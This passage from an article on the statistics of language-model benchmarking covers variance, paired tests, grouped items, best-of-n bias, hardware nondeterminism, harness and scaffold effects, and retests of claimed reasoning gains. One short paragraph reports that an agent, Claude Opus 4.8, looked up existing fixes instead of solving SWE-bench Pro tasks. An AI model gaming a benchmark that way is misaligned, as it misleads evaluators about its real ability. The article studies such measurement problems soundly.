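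Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get a steady score with less compute. Take true-or-false questions on which the model's chance of being right is again spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it is certain to get each item either right or wrong. Its answers no longer vary between runs, but V<sub>items</sub> triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and no number of runs can reduce it. The lower temperature may also change the average score, in which case the evaluator has measured something else.

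### Comparing two models

When two models take different tests, or an analyst has only their total scores, the variance of the difference between the scores is the sum of their variances. If the true accuracies are 72% and 70% and each model answers n questions, the variance of the difference is (0.72 × 0.28 + 0.70 × 0.30)/n, or 0.4116/n.

Researchers usually call a difference significant if two equally good models would show one that large less than 5% of the time, which means it must exceed 1.96 standard errors. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference. For 80% power, the true difference must be 2.80 standard errors, which is 1.96 plus 0.84. Detecting a two-point difference with that power therefore takes 2.80² × 0.4116/0.02², or about 8,080 items per model, where 0.4116 is the sum of the two models' per-item variances. With 198 items, the smallest true difference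 the test would detect 80% of the time is 13 points.

Giving both models the same items helps because they tend to find the same ones hard. Items that both get right, or both get wrong, reveal nothing about which is better and drop out of the comparison. The variance then depends on how often exactly one of them succeeds:

| Share of items on which only one model is right | Items needed to detect 72% against 70% |
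|---|---|
| 41% (unrelated models) | 8,080 |
| 20% | 3,920 |
| 10% | 1,950 |
| 5% | 970 |

McNemar's test, the standard test for such paired results, uses only the questions that one model answers correctly and the other does not. Suppose one model answers 143 of the 198 questions correctly and another answers 139, and they differ on 20 questions, with the first right on 12 and the second on 8. If the models were equally good, each of those 20 questions would be like a fair coin toss, and 20 tosses split 12 to 8 or more unevenly about half the time. The four-question lead is therefore no evidence that the first model is better.

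Wang measured how much pairing helps, using more than 100,000 pairs of models. As a rule of thumb, the variance of a paired difference was about the same as the variance of one model's score, or roughly half that of an unpaired difference. Pairing would therefore cut the 8,080 items to about 4,000. Most of the remaining variance usually came from randomness in the answers, which more runs can remove. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of items was typically less than half the standard error from randomness in the answers. At a ratio of one half, pairing with a very large number of runs would reduce the requirement to about 800 items.

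In one experiment, Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model, using the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The difference between them was not significant in an unpaired analysis. It was 1.7 standard errors in a paired analysis, just short of significance, and 3.5 when the paired analysis also averaged over five successive snapshots of each run, which is far too large to put down to chance. The models and tasks were the same throughout, so an evaluator who stopped at the unpaired analysis would have dismissed a real improvement.

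Miller makes the same case for pairing with a hypothetical pair of models but understates the benefit. If each model's item scores have a variance of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference, from 1/6 to 1/12. Miller gives 1/9, a cut of a third. The error also affects the advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, which is based on needing 969 questions to detect a three-point difference. The corrected number is about 730. But 1,000 is still too few for many uses, because the example assumes that a model's answers do not vary at all between runs. With the answer variance from the earlier table and one run per model, the same test would need about 3,600 questions.

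A paired test requires both models' results on each item, which a table of totals does not provide. A developer who copies a baseline's score from another company's report can use only the unpaired test, the weakest one available.

### Items that come in groups

All these formulas assume that the items are independent. Many benchmarks include several questions about one passage, or one question translated into several languages, and a model that misreads the passage may get every question about it wrong. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages. Miller found that the standard error for one model was 0.44 points under the ordinary formula and 1.34 after allowing for the grouping, so the 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the correction raised the standard error by only 10%.

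In survey statistics, the rule is that sampling items in groups of m multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this rule on GSM-Symbolic, which generates variants of school mathematics problems by changing details in a template. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates. With ten templates, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 51% of the time. With the measured ρ of 0.74, the rule predicts that the standard deviation will increase by a factor of 2.8. The actual factor was about 3.5, mostly because the rule does not account for the limited stock from which the 100 templates were drawn, which made scores in that case vary less.

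A group of tasks gives more information when they have less in common. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software projects, and the correlation within projects (ρ) was only about 0.03. Still, 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random.

Corrections that rely on the test results alone fail when there are very few groups, because it is hard to estimate how much projects differ from only two of them. Qiu instead estimates ρ from other models' published results. Ten earlier submissions to SWE-bench were enough to predict the loss of precision for a typical new one to within about 3%, provided the tasks came from at least two projects, though individual submissions varied more.

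### What weak tests do to a field

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) warned in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that many comparisons in NLP could not detect the improvements they were meant to measure. For each test in GLUE, then a leading collection of language tests, they estimated the smallest improvement over the best existing model that the test would have an 80% chance of detecting (80% power), and compared it with the average gain in papers that claimed a new record.

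| Test | Items | Detectable gain (points) | Average claimed gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |

The larger tests mostly had enough statistical power. Card and colleagues estimated that 46% of all the comparisons they collected had enough power and that about half would have been statistically significant. These estimates come from a statistical model because most of the papers had not tested for significance and the item-level results were not available.

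Low power also exaggerates the improvements that do pass the test. Card and colleagues imagine that 65% of all people prefer one dialogue system to another. A researcher who asks 25 people needs at least 18 of them, or 72%, to choose the better system for a significant result, and has only about a 30% chance of getting one. Every significant result in favour of the better system therefore overstates its lead. If journals and conferences favour significant results, the published record will be too optimistic even if every researcher is honest.

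It is a mistake to treat a non-significant difference as proof that two models are equal. An unpaired test on 198 questions would detect a true difference of two points only about 7% of the time, so a non-significant result is almost no evidence against a difference of that size. The confidence interval for the difference is more useful than whether the difference is significant. An interval from −7 to +11 points rules out very little, whereas one from −0.5 to +0.5 would justify saying that the models are practically equal on this kind of question.

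Some claims need few test items. Wang points out that nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem, because the chance of doing so by luck is close to zero. One success shows that the model can solve such a problem, but not how often. Ranking several models that each solve a few hard problems still requires the usual sample size.

Official guidance now includes much of this. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to report standard errors or intervals, run each item several times and, where possible, use power analysis to choose the number of items. NIST also asks for intervals or standard errors in its draft on benchmark practice, according to the news site Executive Gov. The Network's document sets no minimum numbers and does not cover how to interpret results.

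### Choosing the best of many results

Error bars don't account for selecting a score because it is high. Suppose a team runs one model ten times with different seeds and reports the best run, and that single runs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, a plausible figure for a benchmark of 30 items. Each run has a 93.3% chance of scoring less than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The chance that all ten do so is 0.933^10, or about 50%, so the best run is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the mean about half the time. On average, it is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or 7.4 points.

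If a team compares the best of its ten runs with a single run of an equally good baseline, it will report, on average, an improvement of about seven points where there is none. Choosing the best of two runs adds 2.7 points, and choosing the best of 100 adds 12. The average of the ten runs is unbiased, and randomness in the answers gives it a standard error of only 1.5 points.

The same calculation applies to ten prompts, ten training snapshots or ten model variants on a public leaderboard if they are equally good and their scores vary independently. Usually some are better than others, so choosing the top scorer is sensible, but the score it was chosen for is still likely to be too high. Rerunning it on the same items removes the excess due to lucky answers, but only a test on new items can show whether the prompt happens to suit the original ones.

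The International Network suggests that evaluators who keep tuning and test items separate reserve 20 to 30% of the items for the final score as a starting point. On GPQA-Diamond this would leave 40 to 59 questions, and the standard error of a 72% score would rise from 3.2 points to between 6 and 7. The split removes a bias but makes the result much less precise on small benchmarks. The Network acknowledges that the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of items matters more.

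Testing many differences creates a similar problem. If a team tries 20 changes that do nothing and tests each at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of at least one significant result when the tests are independent. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each difference must exceed about 3.0 standard errors instead of 1.96, and keeping the power at 80% takes nearly twice as many items. Readers can apply the correction only if a paper states how many comparisons its authors made. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 257 papers from 1981 to 2024 and cite warnings from 1997 about reused test sets and from 2017 about uncorrected multiple comparisons.

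### Significant differences in the wrong thing

Significance tests account for random error, but many errors in benchmarking are systematic. If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 95% whether the benchmark has 100 items or 100,000. Adding items of the same quality narrows the confidence interval around 95%, not around the correct score of 100%.

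A significance test treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from an imaginary larger pool. Because people write the questions they can think of and keep those that pass their checks, that pool consists of the questions the same process would produce if it continued, rather than all of graduate science. A significant lead on GPQA-Diamond is therefore evidence of a lead on more questions written and filtered in the same way, and any further claim about scientific ability needs other support.

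GPT-NeoX-20B's scores on the same school science questions differed by 46 points between two set-ups, far more than sampling error could explain. If two developers had each tested their own model in a different one of these set-ups, they could have found a statistically significant gap and concluded that one model was better at science, when the only difference was how the harness presented the questions.

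## Experiments that change only the test conditions

Researchers measure how much a score depends on test conditions by keeping the model and the questions fixed and changing one condition at a time. In 2025, Hochlehnert and colleagues did this with nine open models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. They used three mathematics tests: AIME 2024 (30 problems), AMC 2023 (40 problems), and MATH500 (500 problems).

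| Condition | What they tried | Largest change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 20 seeds | 15 |
| Temperature | 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 | 15 |
| top_p | 0 to 1 | 8 |
| Computing cluster | 5 clusters | 8 |
| Harness | 2 harnesses | 4.5 |

### Seeds and sampling settings

The paper's text gives the effect of the seed as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. The 15 is probably a mistake, because no standard deviation in the results table exceeds 9.0 and a figure caption describes the 15 points only as variation. If 15 points is the gap between the best and worst of 20 runs, the standard deviation is about 4 points, which fits the table much better.

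The swings are also far smaller on the large test. Across the nine models in the table, standard deviations range from 3.2 to 7.7 points on AIME 2024 and from 0.2 to 1.4 on MATH500. MATH500 has 17 times as many problems, which alone would cut the standard deviation to about a quarter. The models also solve 81 to 94% of MATH500, which leaves less room for their answers to vary. The double-digit swings in this study come from small models on tests of 30 or 40 items, so they give no reason to expect such swings from a large model on a benchmark of 500.

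Higher temperatures tended to give better but less stable scores. The other sampling setting, top_p, limits sampling to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, so a value of 0.9 excludes the least likely tokens, which together hold about a tenth of the probability. Higher top_p values generally improved scores without making them less stable.

Some of these differences are due to chance. Even averaged over ten seeds, each AIME score in the comparison has a standard error of about 1.5 points for a typical model. If top_p made no difference, the best and worst of eleven such averages would usually be about five points apart. The 8-point effect is the largest among nine models, so it is weak evidence that top_p matters much.

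*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) provides better evidence on temperature from a larger test, in which three coding models each ran ten times at each of two temperatures on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With the simpler of two set-ups, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at a temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero, and its worst run at 1.0 beat its best run at zero. Devstral-2, a larger model, scored 63.5% at its recommended temperature of 0.2 and 63.8% at zero. Requiring every model to run at temperature zero would therefore lower DeepSWE-preview's score by about a third and barely change Devstral-2's.

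Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend finding the best temperature and top_p for each model, then using those settings across all tasks. This is fairer, provided the evaluator does not tune the settings on the items used for the final score.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters this way on 12 hardware set-ups, which combined two types of graphics processor, two processor counts (two or four), and three batch sizes (the number of prompts processed together). Across the 12 set-ups, the scores of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek had a standard deviation of 9.15 points on AIME 2024 and about 1 point on MATH500.

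The cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Evaluators commonly run models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Suppose a processor adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and 1.0043 is just over halfway to the next representable number, so the result rounds up to 1.0078. If it starts with 1 + 0.0016, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 rounds down to 1 again.

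A language model's output depends on an enormous number of sums, and their rounding errors depend on the order in which the processor adds the numbers, which varies with the hardware and batch size. These errors are usually too small to matter, but reasoning models often reach points where two continuations are almost equally likely. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up, but on another it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Once the model has written a different word, everything after it can differ, including the final answer. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, more than 90% of the DeepSeek model's answers to MATH500 diverged at some point between set-ups. With 32-bit numbers, only 2.2% did, but this format doubles the memory and running time.

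A company's servers group incoming requests into batches, so the batch size changes with demand and users cannot control it. According to an analysis by Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), these changes cause most of the variation that users see at temperature zero, so one customer's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service. The analysis found that the computation usually contains no step where the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish would matter, although that was a more familiar explanation. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) also describes how libraries split up sums differently for different batch sizes.

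There is no obvious reason for rounding errors to favour right answers over wrong ones, so different hardware should make scores noisier but not systematically higher or lower. Yuan and colleagues' results with random sampling are consistent with this. When they averaged 16 runs of the DeepSeek model on AIME 2024 in bfloat16, the standard deviation between hardware set-ups was 1.7 points, and with 64 runs it was 0.4. Given the variation between seeds that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for this model, sampling alone would produce standard deviations of about 1.6 and 0.8 points.

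The largest gap that Hochlehnert and colleagues reported between computing clusters was 8 points, after averaging over several seeds on each cluster. With ten seeds, the best and worst of five identical clusters would typically differ by about four points by chance. The clusters may have differed in some way that lowered scores, or part of the 8-point gap may have been chance.

Setting the temperature to zero can even hide the problem. A researcher who repeats a test on one machine with a fixed batch size may get an identical score each time and conclude that the score is precise, although another laboratory's machine would produce a different one.

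### Cut-off answers, chat templates and harnesses

A harness limits how many tokens a model may write. If a reasoning model reaches the limit before stating an answer, the harness scores the item as wrong. Hochlehnert and colleagues lowered the limit for three models and found that scores fell by amounts that varied with the model and the test. Even with a limit of 32,768 tokens, responses that came close to it were almost always wrong. Long responses that finished well before the limit were also wrong more often than short ones, so a higher limit would fix only some of the failures. A low limit leads to underclaiming, since the model might have reached the right answer with more tokens.

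The choice of chat template can also make a benchmark understate a model's ability. A chat template is the set of markers that separates the user's message from the model's reply. Developers fine-tune chat models on text in this layout, so a harness that omits the markers gives the model unfamiliar input. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared a mathematics prompt inside the model's own template, the template without the extra prompt, and the bare question. Fine-tuned models did best with the first and worst with the last. Models that have only been pretrained can be an exception, and the paper cites evidence that Qwen2.5-Math may do better with no template. If a developer tests a model before and after fine-tuning in the same layout, the difference in scores may therefore reflect the layout as well as the training.

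Harnesses combine many such choices, including how they recognise a correct answer. One that compares text exactly would reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2", while one that checks whether two expressions are mathematically equal would accept it. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the effect of the harness by running two models in lighteval and evalchemy with the same hardware, seeds and sampling settings. One model scored 26.6% in both, and the other, S1.1-7B, scored 22.2% in lighteval and 17.7% in evalchemy. They describe the differences as generally small, at 1 to 2 points, but neither model's difference falls in that range. Since each score is an average of only three runs, the 4.5-point gap is about 1.7 standard errors, which chance could explain. Two models are too few to say whether switching between these harnesses usually matters.

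### Prompt wording, then and now

Older models could be extremely sensitive to the form of a prompt. An early sign was that Hugging Face's three versions of MMLU ranked the same models differently in 2023. According to *The Wording Effect* (2026), Sclar and colleagues reported in 2024 that formatting alone could change accuracy by tens of points. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that the sensitivity persisted in larger models and after instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of instructions and good responses. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews other work from 2024, in which paraphrasing the instructions changed both the scores and the ranking across 20 models and 39 tasks. For Llama-2-70B-chat, the best and worst wordings in one test were 45 points apart.

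In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They traced much of the models' apparent sensitivity to prompt wording to harnesses that compare the probabilities of fixed answers or accept only an exact wording. They concluded that modern models handle different templates better than researchers had believed.

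The most detailed recent test, *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), includes two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. It altered the questions of existing benchmarks in ways that should not change the correct answer. The changes were typos or odd spacing, padding with quotation marks or blank lines, added context such as a persona, and paraphrases written by GPT-4o. The table shows how many points each model lost with the worst change of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

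| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that commercial models are about as sensitive as open ones, which is true for typos. But ordinary harnesses don't add typos, so the typo results show how well a model handles careless users, not why two laboratories get different scores. Padding is closer to the formatting differences between harnesses, and it lowered the commercial models' scores by less than 2 points and the open models' by 5 to 22.

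The figures probably overstate the sensitivity. Each is the drop under the worst change of its type, and Romanou and colleagues ran each test only once, so some of those changes will have looked worst by chance. They acknowledge they cannot separate the effect of a changed prompt from the variation between runs. The same limitation applies to their finding that a single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, since closely matched models can swap places when nothing has changed. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and Romanou and colleagues expect it to do better with more.

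Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on GPQA-Diamond with gpt-oss, an open OpenAI model, set to reason at length, and found no clear effect. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but they varied about as much when the prompt and temperature stayed the same. With 198 questions, the experiment could have missed an effect of a few points, though not one as large as Llama 2 showed. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models than those in *Brittlebench*. For the 2025 models, at least, the form of the prompt seems to change scores on ordinary question-and-answer tests by a few points rather than tens of points.

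### The company that serves the model

An evaluator who uses the right prompt can still fail to match a developer's score because of how they access the model. Several companies may offer the same open model, and when Epoch AI tested popular open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, every model's score varied by provider. Some providers returned empty or unfinished answers, and some imposed a lower output limit than they advertised. Others refused requests because they were receiving too many. One model has three levels of reasoning effort, but with one provider it scored the same on all three because the setting never reached the model. These problems affected newer models more than established ones, which matters because evaluators most want to test a model in the week it comes out.

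Epoch AI tried each question up to three times and then counted any remaining error as a wrong answer. It normally resolves such errors before publishing scores, so the experiment shows how far off a careless evaluation could be. The close match between most developers' GPQA scores and Epoch AI's own shows that careful evaluations do much better, at least on simple tests.

The programming interface can also affect scores. OpenAI has reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified with its newer interface, and MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point gain on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, with its own interface instead of the standard one. Both companies have an interest in promoting their own interfaces. Still, an outsider who uses the standard interface for every model, which seems neutral, may well get a lower score than the developer did.

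### Agents and their scaffolds

An agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. The software around it, called the scaffold, gives the model a list of tools, carries out the actions the model selects and returns the results. A score on an agent benchmark therefore measures the model and the scaffold together.

Bjarnason and colleagues ran their three coding models in two scaffolds, a minimal one they wrote themselves and the more elaborate R2E-Gym. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in the minimal scaffold and about 35% in R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-preview, which was trained using R2E-Gym, solved 31.4% in the minimal scaffold and 34.4% in R2E-Gym. Devstral-2 therefore solved twice as many tasks as DeepSWE-preview in the minimal scaffold but about the same number in R2E-Gym. With 500 tasks and ten runs of each combination, chance cannot explain a difference of that size.

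Agents also vary from run to run, because an early difference can change what they do later. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs often diverged within the first few percent of the tokens. For each combination of model, scaffold and temperature, the best and worst of ten runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% on all five, so its score of 34.4% includes many tasks that it solved only some of the time. Scores on a single task can vary far more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, one agent scored between 0 and 0.679 out of 1 on the same task, though the software started from an identical state each time.

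Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The scores ranged from about 55 to 72%, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. In its review of the benchmark, Epoch AI concludes that the scaffold determines performance as much as the model's abilities do.

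A more elaborate scaffold is not necessarily better, though. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a task takes a skilled person if the model has a 50% chance of completing it. Readers had suspected that METR's simple scaffolds understated what models could do with Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's products for programmers. METR tested this in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). When it resampled the results, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with the simple scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR notes that its versions of the products were still rough, and that programmers normally check on the products as they work, whereas its tasks run unattended.

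These results are compatible if a model needs a scaffold that suits it but gains little from further refinements. A scaffold can also add less when scores are already near the maximum. In September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed leading models at 93 to 97%, all with the same minimal scaffold. A better scaffold could add only a few points to those scores, although a poor one could still lower them.

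As with prompts, an evaluator has to choose between testing models under equal conditions and measuring each model's best performance. Epoch AI suggests using one standard scaffold to compare models and using the leading products to find out what the best models can do.

### Time, tokens and the machine

The evaluator also sets an agent's time limit, token limit and computing environment. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores improved significantly after Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits all at once in February 2026. Epoch AI had to retest key models, and its default graph now leaves out the older scores. More tokens do not always help. METR raised the budget for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and the model's time horizon barely changed.

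Some departures from the standard conditions are harmless. Epoch AI uses only 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 do not run reliably on its systems. It found that leaving them out would change GPT-5 Mini's score on another leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

Memory and processing power also affect scores. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Anthropic ran the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of computing resources. Scores at the most and least generous levels differed by 6 points, more than the usual margin between top models on a leaderboard. Up to about three times the specified resources, the extra capacity mainly prevented crashes unrelated to the agent's work. Beyond that, it let agents solve tasks they could not solve before. Preventing crashes corrects a measurement error, but making more tasks solvable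 changes what the benchmark measures, and no resource limit is obviously the correct one.

The Terminal-Bench (2026) team later found that eight of the 89 tasks had resource limits too tight for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. It corrected these and 20 other tasks in version 2.1, and the score of Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code rose by 12.1%. That gain comes from all the corrections, including fixes to instructions that did not match the tests, so it does not show how much the resource limits had lowered the score.

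Time limits affect models unequally. Terminal-Bench 4.0 adopted an eight-hour limit for every task, which the leading models rarely or never reach, but Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its full run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. Under a tighter limit, a slower model would lose points on tasks it could have solved with more time.

An agent's score also depends on what it can access from its computer. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, examined successful runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified. In 63% of them, the agent had looked up the existing fix instead of working one out. After Cursor hid the projects' later history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The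 gap grew from 12 points to 19, so the open environment had distorted the comparison between the models as well as their individual scores.

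## Claimed improvements retested against correct baselines

An improvement is the difference between two scores, so an error in the baseline score changes it as much as an error in the new one. Suppose a model solves 64% of a set of problems before training and 70% afterwards. If the harness marks a quarter of the untrained model's correct answers as wrong because they are in an unexpected format, the model scores 48%. Training often teaches the model the expected format, so the harness then counts all its correct answers, and a 6-point gain appears to be 22 points.

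Researchers can also weaken a baseline by giving it an unsuitable prompt, cutting off its answers, leaving its settings untuned or training it with faulty software. Some give the new model more attempts than the baseline. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a recurring pattern. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time has a 94% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts, so comparing pass@8 for the new model with pass@1 for the old one can show a large gain even if the two models are identical.

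Researchers are also less likely to notice mistakes in baselines. They look for a bug when their own method scores badly, but a low score for the old method makes theirs look better, so they have less reason to check it. The problem also occurs outside language model research. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites McGreivy and Hakim's study of 76 papers in which researchers claimed that machine learning solved partial differential equations faster than standard numerical methods. Sixty of the papers understated the performance of the standard methods.

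Models that have only been pretrained make especially unreliable baselines, because they have learned to continue text plausibly rather than to answer correctly. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) describes one that writes a wrong option and then explains, as a teacher might, why it is wrong. A harness that reads only the first letter counts this as a reasoning failure. Training the model merely to answer directly could then raise its score.

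### Small mathematics models under one set of conditions

In early 2025, many groups released small models that they said reinforcement learning had made better at mathematics. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested some of these models on six mathematics benchmarks, using the same harness throughout and the best settings they found for each model. They ran every model ten times on the three smallest benchmarks and three times on the others.

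Several of these models started from R1-Distill-1.5B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning one of Alibaba's Qwen models. R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. DeepScaleR, one of its descendants, averaged 37.0% with a standard deviation of 6.6. Dividing each standard deviation by √10 gives standard errors of 1.5 and 2.1, so the standard error of the difference between the averages is √(1.5² + 2.1²), or 2.6. DeepScaleR's gain of 8.3 points is therefore 3.2 standard errors. The table gives the same calculation for seven descendants on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

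| Model | AIME 2024 score | Gain | Gain in standard errors | Gain on AIME 2025 | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 6.0 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 7.6 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
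| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 8.3 | 3.2 | 8.0 | 3.7 |

With seven models, the Bonferroni correction raises the significance threshold from about 2.0 to 2.7 standard errors. On AIME 2024, the gains for DeepScaleR and FastCuRL exceed this threshold, and the gain for STILL-3 falls just short. The Open-RS models show no detectable gain, although their developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks.

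Hochlehnert and colleagues are too harsh in one figure caption, where they suggest that the new methods do not significantly outperform R1-Distill on AIME 2024 because all the improvements lie within the range of its scores. This compares averages of ten runs with the spread of single runs. One lucky run of R1-Distill could well reach 37%, but an average of ten almost never would. The caption also conflicts with the main text, where they describe DeepScaleR's improvements as robust and significant.

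The paper criticizes FastCuRL more than DeepScaleR, but on weak evidence. It describes FastCuRL's gains as overfitting because they did not carry over significantly to AIME 2025. However, FastCuRL gained 4.7 points there, and its gains in the two years differ by only about one standard error. On the other four benchmarks, it scored within three points of DeepScaleR.

Overfitting is easier to see in models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. LIMR raised that model's score on AIME 2024 from 20.7% to 30.7%, but on AIME 2025 the score fell from 8.7% to 7.8%. Contamination or a harder set of problems in 2025 could produce the same pattern. The gains on other benchmarks were solid. Three reinforcement learning methods raised the model's score on MATH500 from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4%. However, Alibaba's own fine-tuned version scored 82.9%, so a user who wanted a model for such problems already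 had a better one. Hochlehnert and colleagues write that Open Reasoner Zero was the only model trained with reinforcement learning that beat Alibaba's version by large margins on every benchmark. In their results table, it did so on five of the six benchmarks and lost on the sixth, 31.6% to 34.9%.

Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, usually written by a larger model, did much better. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to make OpenThinker raised its score from 12.3% to 30.5% on AIME 2024 and from 7.3% to 26.0% on AIME 2025, so the improvement did carry over to newer problems. Its successor, OpenThinker2, reached 53.0% and 41.0%. But OpenThinker2 did worse than the first version on three benchmarks that its developers had left out of their announcement. On MATH500, for example, it scored 81.6%, down from 88.3%.

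These results are good evidence that imitating a stronger model's solutions works, but weaker evidence that supervised fine-tuning is better than reinforcement learning. The models trained by reinforcement learning had no such solutions to learn from at that stage. R1-Distill had already been trained by supervised fine-tuning, so models built on it started with much of the benefit.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also compared models over several attempts. In this comparison, DeepScaleR led R1-Distill on AIME 2024 by 9.0 points with one attempt per problem, but by only 0.2 points with ten. DeepScaleR seems to have become more reliable on problems that R1-Distill could already solve occasionally, rather than able to solve new ones. That reliability is still useful to anyone who wants one answer. For s1.1, a model fine-tuned on worked solutions, the lead over its starting model grew from 5.7 points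 with one attempt to 13.5 with ten.

Tu and colleagues retested several of the same models separately, averaging 32 single attempts per problem. Open-RS3 scored 30.9% on AIME 2024, close to the 29.7% Hochlehnert and colleagues found but well below the 46.7% its developers had reported. The reported score is more than three standard deviations above either retest, so a lucky seed is very unlikely to explain the gap. STILL-3 fell from a reported 39.3% to 31.5%, and DeepScaleR from 43.1% to 38.5%. Other developers' models did not score consistently lower than reported. DAPO-Qwen-32B scored 51.6% against a reported 50.0%, and an Nvidia model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 6.4 points higher than reported on one test and 8.7 points lower on another.

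A model can also score higher because it guesses more often. On a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 unanswered, while a related model trained with reinforcement learning left 63. On the questions both models attempted, their accuracy was almost the same, at 17.4% and 17.1%. Counting unanswered questions as wrong would make the extra guesses look like a gain in knowledge. For DeepSeek's much larger models, accuracy on the questions both attempted did rise, from 27.5% to 34.6%.

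### The dispute over 49% and 64%

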